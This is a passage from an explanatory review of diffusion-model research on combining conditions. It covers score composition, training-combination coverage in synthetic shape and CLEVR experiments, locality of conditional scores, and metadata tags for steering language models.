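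Soiffer and colleagues trained a small network on up to 10,000 points and used 1 to 256 particles. They also ran the same samplers with exact scores from the formulas, which leaves only sampling error. The table gives the average distance from the target over 30 runs, measured by sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares two sets of points along many random directions. The learned scores are those from 10,000 training points:

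| Setting | b | Target variance | Learned scores, 1 particle | Learned scores, 256 particles | Exact scores, 1 particle | Exact scores, 256 particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorized, inside the data | 10 | 1 | 0.075 | 0.078 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Not factorized, inside | 20 | 0.95 | 0.096 | 0.079 | 0.066 | 0.033 |
| Factorized, outside | 1 | 10 | 0.395 | 2.821 | 0.112 | 0.114 |
| Not factorized, outside | 1.1 | 5.2 | 0.852 | 2.832 | 0.638 | 0.082 |

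Inside the training data, the corrector makes almost no difference when the conditions are factorized and reduces the error when they are not, as intended. But for networks trained on only 100 points, more particles made the output worse even inside the training data.

Outside the data, the corrector greatly increases the error when the scores are learned. In the factorized case, the error rises from 0.39 with one particle to 1.18 with four and 2.82 with 256, while exact scores keep it near 0.11. Ignoring the target's shape and placing every sample at the centre would give an error of about 3.2, so using 256 particles is almost as bad. When the conditions are not factorized, the correction reduces the error from 0.64 to 0.08 with exact scores but raises it from 0.85 to 2.83 with learned ones.

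The weight formula explains this. For factorized conditionals the true value of δ₁ · δ₂ is zero, so any differences in weight come only from the network's errors. Resampling then copies the particles whose weights these errors raise, and a larger set of particles includes more extreme errors. This happened even though Soiffer and colleagues capped how much a weight could change in one step.

More training data reduced the error. With one particle in the factorized case, it fell from 0.97 with 100 training points to 0.56 with 1,000 and 0.39 with 10,000, which is still well above the 0.11 achieved with exact scores.

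Correction can still help outside the data if the sampling error starts out large. In another experiment, each distribution consisted of several clusters, and the target lay where every distribution had low probability. With 10,000 training points, the error fell from 3.96 with one particle to 2.17 with 16, then rose to 2.67 with 256. With exact scores, it kept falling, to 1.47.

Soiffer and colleagues also trained a separate network for each distribution, which usually gave worse results. In the factorized case outside the data, the error was 0.76 with one particle and 4.74 with 256. They suggest that sharing one network has a regularising effect. A likely reason is that the scores for a condition and for the background should cancel on the axis that the condition does not affect, and a shared network may make similar mistakes in both, so the mistakes cancel too. However, separate networks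 did better in the cluster experiment outside the data, with an error of 1.36 at 256 particles.

### Couches, paintings and coffee tables

For a test on images, Soiffer and colleagues generated photographs of rooms with FLUX and trained a new diffusion model on them. The rooms were empty or contained a couch, a second object or both. The second object was either a framed painting, which hangs on the wall and rarely overlaps with a couch, or a coffee table, which has to fit on the floor with the couch. The conditions are roughly factorized only when the second object is the painting.

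For the test inside the training data, the background contained all four kinds of room equally often, and rooms with both objects made up 49% of the images for each condition. Ordinary sampling usually drew the couch and the painting correctly but sometimes left one out, and using 16 particles corrected this. With the couch and the coffee table, ordinary sampling often failed to draw both, and many images were warped. Using 16 particles produced rooms with both objects for this pair too.

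For the test outside the training data, rooms with both objects made up only 1.7% of the images for the background and for each condition. With the painting, ordinary sampling sometimes produced both objects but often just one, and using 16 particles mainly added warping. The couch and the coffee table never appeared together, and the images were severely warped. Soiffer and colleagues show sample images but report no success rates.

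They say that the target in this test still consists almost entirely of rooms with both objects, but the proportions they give imply otherwise. Multiplying the shares for the two conditions and dividing by the share in the background gives:

| Room | Background | Couch condition | Second-object condition | Composed target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 95% | 1.7% | 1.7% | under 0.1% |
| Couch only | 1.7% | 95% | 1.7% | 49.6% |
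| Second object only | 1.7% | 1.7% | 95% | 49.6% |
| Both | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 0.9% |

A perfect sampler would therefore draw a single object in about 99% of these rooms, the same problem as with the captions "a cat" and "a dog". For the test inside the data, the same calculation gives both objects in 96% of rooms, as intended. The missing couches and tables are therefore not evidence of score error, but the warping is, because no room in the training data was warped. The main evidence that score error can outweigh sampling error comes from the Gaussian experiments, where the targets are exact.

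Soiffer and colleagues conjecture, without proving it, that in some settings of this kind no sampling method can efficiently produce the right distribution from an ordinary diffusion model. Their exact results cover only Gaussians and factorized conditionals, and all their experiments use the rule that divides by a background. They limit their conclusions to models that are trained in the standard way and not specially designed to combine conditions. They expect better results from models that learn separate representations of objects or causes, and possibly from latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion, which they did not test.

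## Synthetic shapes: how many combinations must training include

Soiffer and colleagues found that adding predictions breaks down when the target lies outside the training data. A network that receives all its conditions together has a similar problem, because it must generalise to combinations missing from its training data. It is hard to measure how well text-to-image models do this, since few people know which combinations their training images contain. Researchers therefore train small diffusion models on drawn shapes, where they can choose which combinations to include.

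### The Visual Generative Lab

*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (Sethi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Visual Generative Lab, a framework for such experiments. The researchers draw plain shapes on images of 64 × 64 pixels and vary six attributes: size, position, rotation, count, shape and colour. For each experiment they train a new diffusion transformer with about 22 million parameters. The network receives no text, so no text encoder can mix up the pairing. Instead, it receives each attribute in its own token, such as a number for a radius of 12 pixels or a label for "triangle".

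A program scores the images by fixed rules, separating the object from the background and measuring it. The position counts as correct if it is within two pixels of the right one, and the size if the object's area is within about 10% of the right area. Sethi and colleagues applied the same rules to correctly drawn images, and every image passed.

To test a pair of attributes, they list all combinations of the training values in a grid and train on a share of them, called the coverage. They then test the model in four categories:

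- **A:** combinations from the training set
- **B:** held-out combinations, in which both values appeared in training but never together
- **C:** combinations with one value outside its training range
- **D:** combinations with both values outside their training ranges

The training shapes have radii from 6 to 14 pixels and appear in four of the five columns. Radii of 16 and 18 pixels and the fifth column are for categories C and D.

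### Accuracy on held-out pairs

The table gives the accuracy of each attribute in category B, averaged over six training runs. In category A, every pair scored at least 99%.

| Pair | 25% coverage | 50% coverage | 75% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour / shape | 94.5 / 93.2 | 95.6 / 98.0 | 100 / 100 |
| Colour / position | 97.4 / 99.5 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Colour / count | 79.9 / 38.2 | 96.1 / 37.7 | 99.9 / 97.4 |
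| Position / size | 99.8 / 46.3 | 100 / 96.0 | 100 / 99.7 |
| Position / shape | 97.6 / 12.9 | 99.6 / 54.6 | 100 / 100 |
| Position / rotation | 64.9 / 5.6 | 95.3 / 73.8 | 100 / 100 |
| Size / shape | 26.2 / 34.4 | 50.5 / 82.5 | 72.3 / 93.7 |
| Shape / count | 13.3 / 69.6 | 13.7 / 83.7 | 10.0 / 46.4 |

When training included 75% of the combinations, the model handled six of the eight attribute pairs almost perfectly. At 25%, it failed on most of them, usually getting one attribute wrong much more often than the other. For position and shape, it put the object in the right place 98% of the time but drew the right shape only 13% of the time.

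Size and shape are difficult partly because the same size value gives different areas for different shapes. A size of 12 gives a circle 24 pixels across or a triangle with 24-pixel sides, which has a much smaller area. At 75% coverage, two thirds of the size errors were size-12 triangles that the model drew about 8% too large.

Shape and count fail because neighbouring objects merge. The objects are about 10 pixels wide and sit in a row with their centres 12.5 pixels apart, which leaves gaps of only about 2.5 pixels. In 79% of the test images at 75% coverage, objects touched and formed one blob, which the scoring rules match to no shape. The rules can often still split the blob to count the objects, so count scores higher than shape. The 10% score for shape therefore mostly reflects merging and doesn't mean that the model usually drew the wrong shape.

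Tight spacing can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same models drew the training combinations correctly at this spacing, and the colour and count images used it too. The small number of combinations probably contributes. Four shapes and three counts make only 12, so even at 75% coverage each shape appeared with two or three different counts on average.

### More combinations or more images

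In these experiments every training combination had the same number of images, so higher coverage also meant more images and longer training. To separate coverage from the number of images, Sethi and colleagues fixed the total at 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 images of coloured shapes. They spread these over 8, 16 or 24 of the 32 combinations, giving 208 to 1,875 images per combination.

For each total number of training images, accuracy on the held-out combinations rose as training included more combinations, even though there were fewer images of each. Adding images without adding combinations made no consistent difference. When trained on 24 combinations and 10,000 images, the model got both colour and shape right in every held-out image.

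They then varied the number of shapes (four or eight) and colours (eight or 16), using about 15,000 images each time. What mattered was roughly how many colours the model had seen each shape in:

| Colours per shape in training, on average | Accuracy on held-out combinations, by setting |
|---|---|
| 2 | 38%, 42% |
| 4 | 59%, 90%, 100%, 100% |
| 6 | 100%, 100% |
| 8 | 100%, 100% |
| 12 | 100%, 100% |

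The percentage of combinations included in training predicts accuracy less well. With four shapes and eight colours, 25% coverage gave 38% accuracy, but with eight shapes and 16 colours the same coverage gave 100%. This is probably because a model can learn triangles in two colours as separate pictures, while seeing them in many colours makes it easier to learn the shape once and reuse it.

The number of shapes per colour probably matters too. In the setting that scored 59%, each shape came in four colours, but each colour appeared on only one shape on average. A model could fit that data by using the colour to predict the shape. The total number of combinations predicts accuracy about as well as the number of colours per shape, and twelve settings are too few to separate their effects. Five of the settings, including four of the six with six or more colours per shape, have only one training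 run each.

In the position and shape experiment, the model saw each shape in about ten positions at 50% coverage but drew the right shape in only 54.6% of held-out images, so six is not a general threshold either. Results at low coverage also vary a lot. Colour and shape each scored over 93% at a nominal 25% coverage in the first experiment, which had 11 training combinations instead of eight and differed in its noise and training length.

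The finding about extra images may depend on how simple these pictures are. Two images of a red triangle differ in little more than background shade, tint and noise, so the second adds almost nothing. Extra photographs of a red car may add more, because they can show different cars, angles and streets.

Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) used more varied scenes in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* Their three grids pair the colours of a sphere and a cube, the colour and number of spheres, and the colour of a sphere and its direction from a brown sphere. Each grid has ten values per side. They removed up to eight of each grid's ten diagonals from training. Removing a diagonal takes one partner from every value, so every value kept at least two.

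Accuracy on the missing combinations fell on all three grids as more diagonals were removed. Unlike in the Visual Generative Lab, more images helped, but they didn't make up for the missing combinations. The sphere and cube, which directly test attribute binding, were the most robust, and directions were the least. With half the grid missing, the colour errors were near misses, such as purple turning towards red or blue, and the counts were usually off by one. The wrong directions showed no clear pattern.

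They also trained a model on pairs of everyday objects, leaving some pairs out. When they asked for a missing pair, the model often drew only one of the objects, as early versions of Stable Diffusion did. Jeong and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of current diffusion models. That is a strong conclusion to draw from small models trained from scratch, since a larger model might need to see fewer combinations in training.

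### When one attribute leaves its range

Values outside the training range are harder than held-out combinations of familiar values, even for a single attribute. Sethi and colleagues trained a model on circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels. It drew unseen sizes within that range correctly 97% of the time. Above the range, it succeeded up to a radius of 24 and failed at 27 and above. Raising the number of training images from 10,000 to 80,000 did not extend the range of values drawn correctly for any attribute they tested.

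When a prompt specifies two attributes, an unfamiliar value for one can also make the model less accurate on a familiar value for the other. In the position and size models at 75% coverage, out-of-range positions lowered size accuracy from 99.7% to 8.9%, although the requested sizes were all in range. Out-of-range sizes left position accuracy at 100%. Out-of-range positions also lowered rotation accuracy from 100% to 54.4% and shape accuracy from 100% to 33.0%, but colour accuracy stayed at 99.9%.

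A model trained on four attributes at once showed the same asymmetry:

| Test | Size | Position | Shape | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out combinations, all values in range | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Size out of range | 54.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Position out of range | 79.5% | 0% | 32.0% | 100% |

Sethi and colleagues describe this as coupling between the attributes, but much of it may come from badly drawn objects. When only position was out of range, 65% of the four-attribute model's images contained a malformed object that matched no shape. In the models trained on position alone, circles far outside the training range tended to move back towards it, sometimes leaving a fragment behind. A malformed object can easily have the wrong area and no recognisable shape, but it still has a colour. By contrast, an object of the wrong size can be intact and in the right place.

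The strength of the effect varies between training runs. An out-of-range position lowered size accuracy to 30.9% in one model trained on size, position and shape, and to 84.7% in another that differed only in its training run.

Sethi and colleagues also replaced the numbers with CLIP's encoding of a sentence stating the value. The models still drew every trained size and angle correctly, but accuracy fell from 96.8% to 13.3% on unseen sizes between the trained ones, and from 100% to 60.9% on unseen angles. This was a single run, but it suggests that a text encoder can make generalisation harder even when it keeps the trained values distinct. CLIP's vector for a sentence stating 12.5 need not lie between its vectors for 12 and 13.

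### When four combinations are enough

Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025) got good results from far fewer combinations in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*. They drew circles that were blue or red and large or small, on a light or dark background, which gave eight classes. They trained a diffusion model on four of these classes, with 50,000 images each. One was a base class, and each of the other three differed from it in one attribute.

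The model generated the other four classes correctly, including the one that differs from the base in all three attributes, though Ge and colleagues show only sample images and give no accuracy figures. Three of the attribute values had appeared in only one training class each, fewer than the six partners that were enough for coloured shapes. But each attribute had only two values, and the training set included each change from the base on its own.

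Many patterns fit the same four classes, and Ge and colleagues propose that the model finds the correct one because it is the simplest. They tested this with a small network trained to return the three numbers it received. After training near four corners of a cube, it also gave the right answers near the other four. They then trained networks to be right at the first four corners but wrong at the rest, and these needed larger weights. If training favours small weights, it will tend to find the intended solution. This is plausible, but copying three numbers is much simpler than drawing, and they did not measure the complexity of the diffusion model itself.

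The experiment builds on *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023), which followed how such abilities develop during training. Its images varied in shape, colour and size, again with two values each. The training set was again a base class plus the three classes that differ from it in one attribute. The model learned these four classes first. By about the 20th pass through the data it could draw combinations one change away from a training class, and by about the 40th it could suddenly draw the one that was two changes away.

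They explain the jump by multiplication. Suppose a model has a probability *p* of learning each of *n* separate abilities at every step. The probability that it has learned all of them by step *t* is

P = [1 − (1 − p)ᵗ]ⁿ.

If each of three abilities has a 50% chance of being in place, there is a 12.5% chance that all three are. At 90% each, the chance is 73%. In the experiment, colour was the bottleneck, because most training images were red and the model kept drawing red objects until late in training. The improvement looked sudden partly because Okawa and colleagues defined accuracy as the product of three classifiers' probabilities. An additive measure showed much smoother progress.

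They also trained on a different set of four classes, in which the only small object was a blue triangle. When they asked for small circles, the model drew small triangles. This set also covered half the classes and included every value, so coverage alone can't explain why one set worked and the other didn't. Fine-tuning on large blue triangles did not correct the error, and fine-tuning on small circles made the model forget combinations it had already learned.

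The choice of combinations seems to matter less when training includes more of them. Sethi and colleagues drew five random sets of 16 from the 32 coloured shapes. Training on four of the sets gave 100% accuracy on the held-out combinations, and training on the fifth gave 87.5%.

### Restoring independence between attributes

The model that drew small triangles had learned a link between size and shape that existed only in its training set. Gaudi and colleagues measured such links in their coloured digits. Given an image, they used the diffusion model as a classifier and compared its probability for each digit and colour together with the product of its separate probabilities. The average difference was 0.16 when all combinations were equally common in training, 0.30 when some were more common than others, and 2.75 when some were missing. (They call it a Jensen–Shannon divergence, which normally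 cannot exceed one, so only the comparison between the figures is informative.)

In *Compositional World Knowledge Leads to High Utility Synthetic Data*, Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) removed all blonde women from a set of celebrity photographs. Every blonde person left was a man, so a model that learns what "blonde" looks like from this set also learns to draw men. Adding more photographs chosen in the same way would not correct this. Some of the blonde women in the generated images had beards, and the share of generated faces that matched the request fell to 41.3%, from 96.6% when training included all combinations.

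Adding the CoInD penalty to the training objective raised the share of matching faces to 85.4%. The measure of dependence fell from 1.68 to 0.36, about the same as for the model that had seen every combination. Like the parser in SynGen, the penalty adds information that the model did not get from its data, in this case the assumption that hair colour and gender are independent given the image. If two attributes do depend on each other given the image, the penalty would teach the model something false.

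The faces were also useful as training data. A classifier trained on images from an ordinary diffusion model to recognise blonde hair was right 55.8% of the time on the group of people it classified least accurately. Training on CoInD images instead raised this to 80.7%, but overall accuracy fell from 90.0% to 84.1%.

CoInD also helped when there were more attributes. Gaudi and colleagues tested it on rendered scenes with six attributes, using the training design that worked for the small circles, in which combinations start from one base and vary one attribute at a time. Adding the separate predictions of an ordinary diffusion model produced the requested scene 51.6% of the time, compared with 83.8% when training included all combinations. CoInD raised these figures to 91.1% and 95.3%. Training on each attribute's separate effect was therefore not enough for the ordinary model, at least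 when it had to combine separate predictions.

The penalty helped much less with smiling men, the combination missing from the training data in the other face experiment. With the penalty, the success rate rose only from 2.5% to 8.6% when the model received both attributes together, and it fell from 10.6% to 8.8% when the model's separate predictions were added. The measure of dependence dropped only from 2.44 to 1.82, so the training did not make the attributes close to independent.

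## CLEVR scenes: the form of the condition decides whether it extends

The shape experiments tested new pairings of familiar values. A request can also be new because it has more parts than any training example, such as when a model trained on scenes of up to three objects is asked to draw seven. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) trained several diffusion models on the same CLEVR scenes and changed only how the network received the objects' locations. That choice largely determined whether a model could draw more than three objects.

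### Three ways to state where the objects are

The main training set had 500,000 images with one object, 500,000 with two and 500,000 with three. Shapes, colours and sizes varied at random, and the network received only locations. Every model used the same image network, with 124 million parameters, and sampled without guidance. The locations took one of these forms:

- The full grid divides the image into 16 × 16 cells and records how many objects have their centre in each cell, usually zero or one.
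- The single-mark grid has the same cells but marks only one object, chosen at random. Any other objects appear in the picture without a mark.
- The coordinate list has ten slots. Each object's coordinates go into a random slot, and the other slots stay empty.

To find each model's limit, Bradley requested more and more locations and had a classifier count the objects in 1,024 images. A model passes at *K* locations if at least half of its images contain *K* objects or more and at least 90% contain *K* − 2 or more. The limit is the largest number up to which it passes every time:

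| Form of the condition | Trained on 1 object | Trained on 1–3 | Trained on 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| Single-mark grid | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Coordinate list | 1 | 3 | 6 |

When asked for seven objects, the full-grid model trained on up to three drew exactly seven in 79% of images and six in most of the rest.

The single-mark model could reach its limit of two even if it ignored the second mark. Its training scenes contained one, two or three objects equally often, so a model that ignored the second mark would still draw two or more objects two-thirds of the time, which is enough to pass. When given two marks, the model drew one object in 33% of images, two in 38% and three in 29%, which is close to an even split. The limit of three after training on up to five objects has the same explanation.

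With the coordinate list, the model drew all three requested objects only 77% of the time, even though three was within the training range. Its limit of six after training on up to five also looks too high, because only 40% of the images at that limit contained six objects or more. Bradley doesn't isolate why the list does worse than the grid, but a likely reason is that a slot in the list can refer to any place, while a grid cell always refers to the same place, so the network can learn once what a mark there does.

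The limit depends on how many of the objects the condition marks, as well as on its format. When the grid marked a random number of them, instead of all or just one, the limit was five.

Incomplete labels, such as single marks, can suit a method that adds separate predictions. Bradley and colleagues had used them this way and generated more objects than any training scene contained. Each run of the network receives one mark, just as in training. A single network that reads all the marks together can be unprepared, because it has never seen two at once. *Factored Diffusion Policies* (2026) reports a similar success in robot control. Its training randomly blanks parts of the task description, so that one shared network learns to make a separate prediction for each part. Combining those predictions got the robot through 26 of 30 gates in held-out tasks.

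### Local conditional scores

Niedoba and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, studied diffusion models without detailed prompts and closely reproduced their output by combining many small denoisers that each work on a local part of the image. Bradley's explanation extends this idea from pixels to conditions.

The score tells the sampler how to change each pixel. It is a *local conditional score* if the change at pixel *i* depends only on a limited set of pixels Nᵢ and a limited set of conditions Lᵢ:

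s(x | c)[i] = ∇ᵢ log p(x on Nᵢ | c on Lᵢ).

For a pixel at the lower left of a CLEVR scene, Nᵢ would be the surrounding pixels and Lᵢ would be the mark for an object there, if there is one. A mark at the upper right would not affect that pixel.

Such scores correspond exactly to a certain kind of distribution. Suppose that each condition cⱼ controls its own region Mⱼ of the image, that no two regions overlap, and that

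p(x | c₁, …, c_k) = p(x on the remaining pixels) · Πⱼ p(x on Mⱼ | cⱼ).

These are the factorized conditionals from the work on adding predictions, here within a single model. Bradley proves that a distribution has this form if and only if its score is local, meaning that the score at each pixel in Mⱼ depends only on the pixels in Mⱼ and on cⱼ.

One direction follows from taking the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum with one term per region. Differentiating with respect to a pixel in the cube's region leaves only the cube's term. This still holds with noise, as it does for added predictions.

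For the other direction, suppose the score at pixel *i* does not change when pixel *k* in another region changes. Then

∂² log p / ∂xᵢ ∂xₖ = 0

for every such pair, so log p must be a sum of separate functions, one for each region. Each function depends only on its own condition, because the scores do. Exponentiating the sum gives back the product.

A network with local scores should be able to extend to more objects, since nine marked locations give it nine tasks it has already learned. But the theorem doesn't establish that training will produce such a network. Many other rules also fit scenes with up to three objects, and some of them fail at four.

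Real scenes fit the product only approximately because objects overlap and cast shadows. Bradley proves that the error from using local scores is at most the sum of the regions' departures from independence, and that these departures shrink as noise increases. A local rule could therefore determine the number and position of objects in the early, noisy steps and leave the shadows to later steps.

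### Measuring what each part of the image depends on

Bradley then tested whether the models that extend have local scores. Each model had to draw four objects, one more than in training. The study measured dependence on pixels by calculating how much the network's output at one pixel changes with each pixel of the input. To measure dependence on conditions, it removed one location at a time and recorded how the output changed at each point in the image.

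At high noise, the full-grid model's output at each marked place depended almost entirely on that place's own mark. The single-mark model's output there depended on several distant marks or on none. Yet its dependence on pixels was about as local as the full-grid model's, so pixel locality is not enough for extension. The list model's dependence on both the condition and the pixels was non-local.

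At low noise, both grid models mostly stopped responding to the marks and cleaned up each patch based on its surroundings. The result therefore depends mainly on how the conditions act in the early, high-noise steps. This agrees with the attention experiments on Stable Diffusion, where later steps no longer moved objects.

Bradley also compared seven models at three points in training. The more locally the marks acted, the further a model tended to extend beyond its training range. This is only a correlation. The measurements come from requests that the failing models could not handle, so non-local dependence could be a symptom of failure instead of its cause.

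### Building locality into the network

A direct intervention gives better evidence. Bradley built a version of the network that processes each of the 16 × 16 cells separately. For each cell, it takes the surrounding block of 5 × 5 cells, which is 40 pixels wide. The network receives only the noisy pixels and marks inside that block, along with the block's position in the image. It denoises the block, and the sampler keeps only the central cell. A distant mark cannot affect the result. The training scenes and the form of the labels stayed the same:

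| Condition and training scenes | Limit, ordinary network | Limit, local network |
|---|---|---|
| Single-mark grid, 1 object | 1 | 5 |
| Single-mark grid, 1–3 objects | 2 | 9 |
| Single-mark grid, 1–5 objects | 3 | 10 |
| Coordinate list, 1–3 objects | 3 | 9 |

As a control, Bradley enlarged the blocks to the size of the whole image, and the single-mark model failed again. Training on patches therefore works only if the patches are small.

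The limits of nine are less certain than they look. With nine marks, the local single-mark model drew nine or more objects in 65% of its images, but nearly half of those images had ten. The classifier counts objects wherever they are, and this model had learned from scenes with unmarked objects, so some of the nine may be at unmarked locations. But the training scenes had only one unmarked object on average, which is too few to explain most of the rise from two to nine.

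The local list model drew nine or more objects in only 43% of its images, below the stated threshold of half. It also often misplaced objects, even when asked for three or fewer. But it could draw at least 12 objects, while the ordinary list model could hardly draw more than three anywhere. The local model trained on single objects sometimes merged neighbouring objects, though any extension from such training is remarkable.

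The intervention shows that locality can cause extension. It is less informative about how an ordinary network might acquire locality, because the researcher decides in advance which marks each patch can use. SynGen's parser plays a similar role. Soiffer and colleagues argue that combining conditions outside the training data calls for changes to training or architecture, and the local network is a working example. The full-grid model, however, learned local scores without this restriction.

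### Conditions that affect the whole image

A condition such as "in the style of Van Gogh" changes every pixel, so pixel locality can't explain why a model might draw a new subject in a familiar style.

As with added predictions, the product formula could still hold for features instead of pixels. If it does, the same equivalence applies, and the score of a style feature depends only on the style condition and other style features. "Local" here means that each feature depends on few others, wherever they are in the picture.

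This is harder to learn because the network has to find the transformation from pixels to features, and its inverse, as well as the dependencies. Strictly, it needs a different transformation at each noise level, because transforming a noisy image is not the same as adding noise to a transformed one. Bradley considers it unclear how feasible this is.

A CLEVR experiment with colours suggests that some extension is possible without locations. The network received the number of objects of each colour, again with every object counted and a fixed place in the input for each colour. After training on scenes of up to five objects, it was asked for seven colours. Of 64 images, 16 had all seven in roughly the right colours and 42 had six. The 16 images make up 25% of the total, which just meets the looser threshold set for a manual count.

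### What SDXL's pixels and features show

Bradley looked for the same structures in SDXL, using a prompt for a photograph with a dog on the left, a horse in the middle and a cat on the right. The study replaced one word's vector at a time with a padding vector and measured the change at different places in the image. SDXL's dependence on pixels was fairly local, especially at low noise, but each word had nearly the same influence at different places when averaged over ten seeds. In the example shown, SDXL left out the cat.

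This test may understate how separately SDXL handles the three animals. CLIP's vector for "cat" also contains information about the earlier words "horse" and "dog", so removing that vector can affect the horse and dog regions. The remaining vectors, including the end-of-text ones, may still contain information about the cat.

For features, Bradley used a simpler test. If two conditions change separate features, the average changes they cause should be perpendicular:

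(μᵢ − μ_b) · (μⱼ − μ_b) = 0,

where μᵢ is the average feature vector for condition *i* and μ_b the average for a blank prompt. The study ran 24 prompts for animals, art styles, foods and accessories through SDXL and compared the activations inside the network. Prompts from the same group caused similar changes, while those for "cat" and "Van Gogh", for example, had much less in common. The same comparison on the pixels of the finished images showed little or no grouping.

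The sample pictures fit this pattern. SDXL combined a cat, sushi and Van Gogh's style more successfully than a horse, a dog and a cat. Similar subjects probably compete for the same features, which would also explain why composable diffusion did so badly on prompts with two animals.

The evidence is suggestive at best, because perpendicular changes are necessary but not sufficient for the product formula. Bradley's summary also compares similarity within groups with similarity between groups, while the theory requires the similarity between separate conditions to be zero.

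### From labelled locations to free text

The full-grid model received every object's location in a fixed format. Captions are vaguer and often leave things out. Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, measured the cost of both, using shapes that vary in colour, shape and size, with four of the eight combinations in training. They trained the same kind of diffusion model with exact labels, with CLIP's encoding of a full description, and with descriptions that sometimes omitted an attribute. These are the percentages of images with every attribute correct:

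| Condition in training | Trained combinations | All new combinations | New combination two changes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact labels | 97.3 | 98.4 | 96.9 |
| Full descriptions | 74.2 | 65.6 | 48.4 |
| Partial descriptions | 76.6 | 47.3 | 1.6 |

Switching from labels to text made the model worse even at combinations it had trained on, so much of that drop isn't a failure to extend to new combinations. The effect of omissions is clearer, because the model was about as accurate on trained combinations with partial descriptions as with full ones, but its accuracy on new combinations was 18 points lower and fell almost to zero on the hardest one. In a related experiment with labels, Farid and colleagues dropped each label 10% of the time during training, and the model usually failed on new combinations. For example, it made a large blue triangle red, like the large triangles in the training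 set. The single-mark grid has the same defect, but worse, because it leaves out every object but one.

The text encoder also affects whether the conditions reach the image network separately. Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, trained small models on prompts such as "red square above and to the left of blue circle". One version encoded each word as a fixed random vector plus a code for its position in the sentence. In that model, one attention head used the relation to mark where the first object should go, and a later head used the shape to draw the object there. Disabling the first head for relation words cut relation accuracy from 67% to 33%.

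With T5 as the encoder, the model learned the task equally well but in a different way. T5 had already mixed information across the sentence, so the vector for the second shape also contained the relation. Hiding the relation words made little difference, while hiding the second shape's word lowered accuracy on shapes, binding and relations by 50%. Adding "the" before an object greatly reduced this model's accuracy on relations, while the model with random vectors stayed fairly stable. Two models can therefore perform equally well on familiar prompts but very differently on slightly altered ones, as the CLEVR models did on one to three objects and on seven.

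Wang and colleagues show that a model can learn from text to handle conditions separately, at least when the prompts follow a simple template and mention every object. However, random word vectors can't replace a real encoder, because they carry no information about meaning.

There is much less evidence from ordinary captions, because it is hard to establish that a prompt is new. Bradley searched the captions of a model trained on 50 million Flickr images. The search found a caption about a mural that matched "a cat eating sushi", which had seemed a safe example of a new combination. It found no match for "a cow jumping over a candlestick", and the model still drew some plausible pictures of it. The example shows that extension from free text is possible, but not how often it works, because Bradley reports no success rate for that prompt.

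## Several tags at once in a language model

The CLEVR models generalized furthest beyond their training when every object had a label in a fixed place in the input. Some researchers propose steering text predictors with tags for author, date and quality. These tags could work the same way, as fields that a user fills in.

### The tagging proposal

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, discuss how to get useful research out of a text predictor, such as research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. They want the model to predict what capable human researchers would write, so the context has to make good research likely. Given only the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", GPT-3.5 wrote that no single solution exists. When "ARC Technical Report", which points to a specialist research group, came before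 the title, it wrote an introduction that claimed to present a solution.

Research from 2050 should be better than today's, so a future date is an attractive condition. But a model that has only seen past text may treat a document dated 2050 as one written today and given that date. Hubinger and colleagues found weak signs of this. One version of GPT-3.5 often accepted a newspaper article as authentic when it had a date before 2022 and rejected the same article when it had a later one. But the model was inconsistent, and could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100.

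One remedy they suggest is to mark every training text with its true date and web address. A user could then request a post from a particular research forum with a future date. They would place the tags at random points in the text and in random order. This would also let the user stop the model partway and have it predict the tags for what it has written so far, to check whether the text still fits the request.

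Tags for author and quality would extend the scheme. The useful combinations of tags are almost bound to be rare, because they include a strong author, a late date and a level of quality that few documents reach.

### What tags do in training

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested a single tag, the document's web domain. They put it before each document's text for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%, so that the model would also work without tags. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way matched the average benchmark score of a model trained without tags on 50% more text.

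The tag also steered the finished model's output in tests that varied one tag at a time. On a commonsense test, the model scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Wikipedia's address made toxic output less likely. Invented addresses, such as one for a fact quiz, also worked, so the model could use the meaning of a tag it had never seen.

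Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) found in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* that only web addresses sped up training, while topic and format tags were effective for steering. A tag can therefore steer well without improving training, and vice versa.

Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) tested two tags, separately and together, in *Beyond URLs*. With either a full web address or a finely graded quality score alone, a model trained on 60 billion tokens matched an untagged model trained on 100 billion. With both tags, the model learned faster at first but ended up performing about as well as the untagged one. The researchers conclude that the model with both tags used neither consistently.

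The test questions came with an empty tag field, so the scores measure how much the model had learned in general. Despite the apparent collapse, they don't show whether the model could write a text that matched both an address and a quality score. The two tags also overlap, because a site's address is already a good indication of the quality of its pages.

Relying on tags can make a language model worse at inferring attributes from text alone. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial grammars, so the researchers knew the hidden attributes of each text. Given only a short prompt, models trained with tags inferred these attributes less accurately than models trained without tags.

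### Where a tag could get lost

Image models can lose a condition in the text encoder, attention, the learned distribution or the sampling rule. Language models differ from them in all four.

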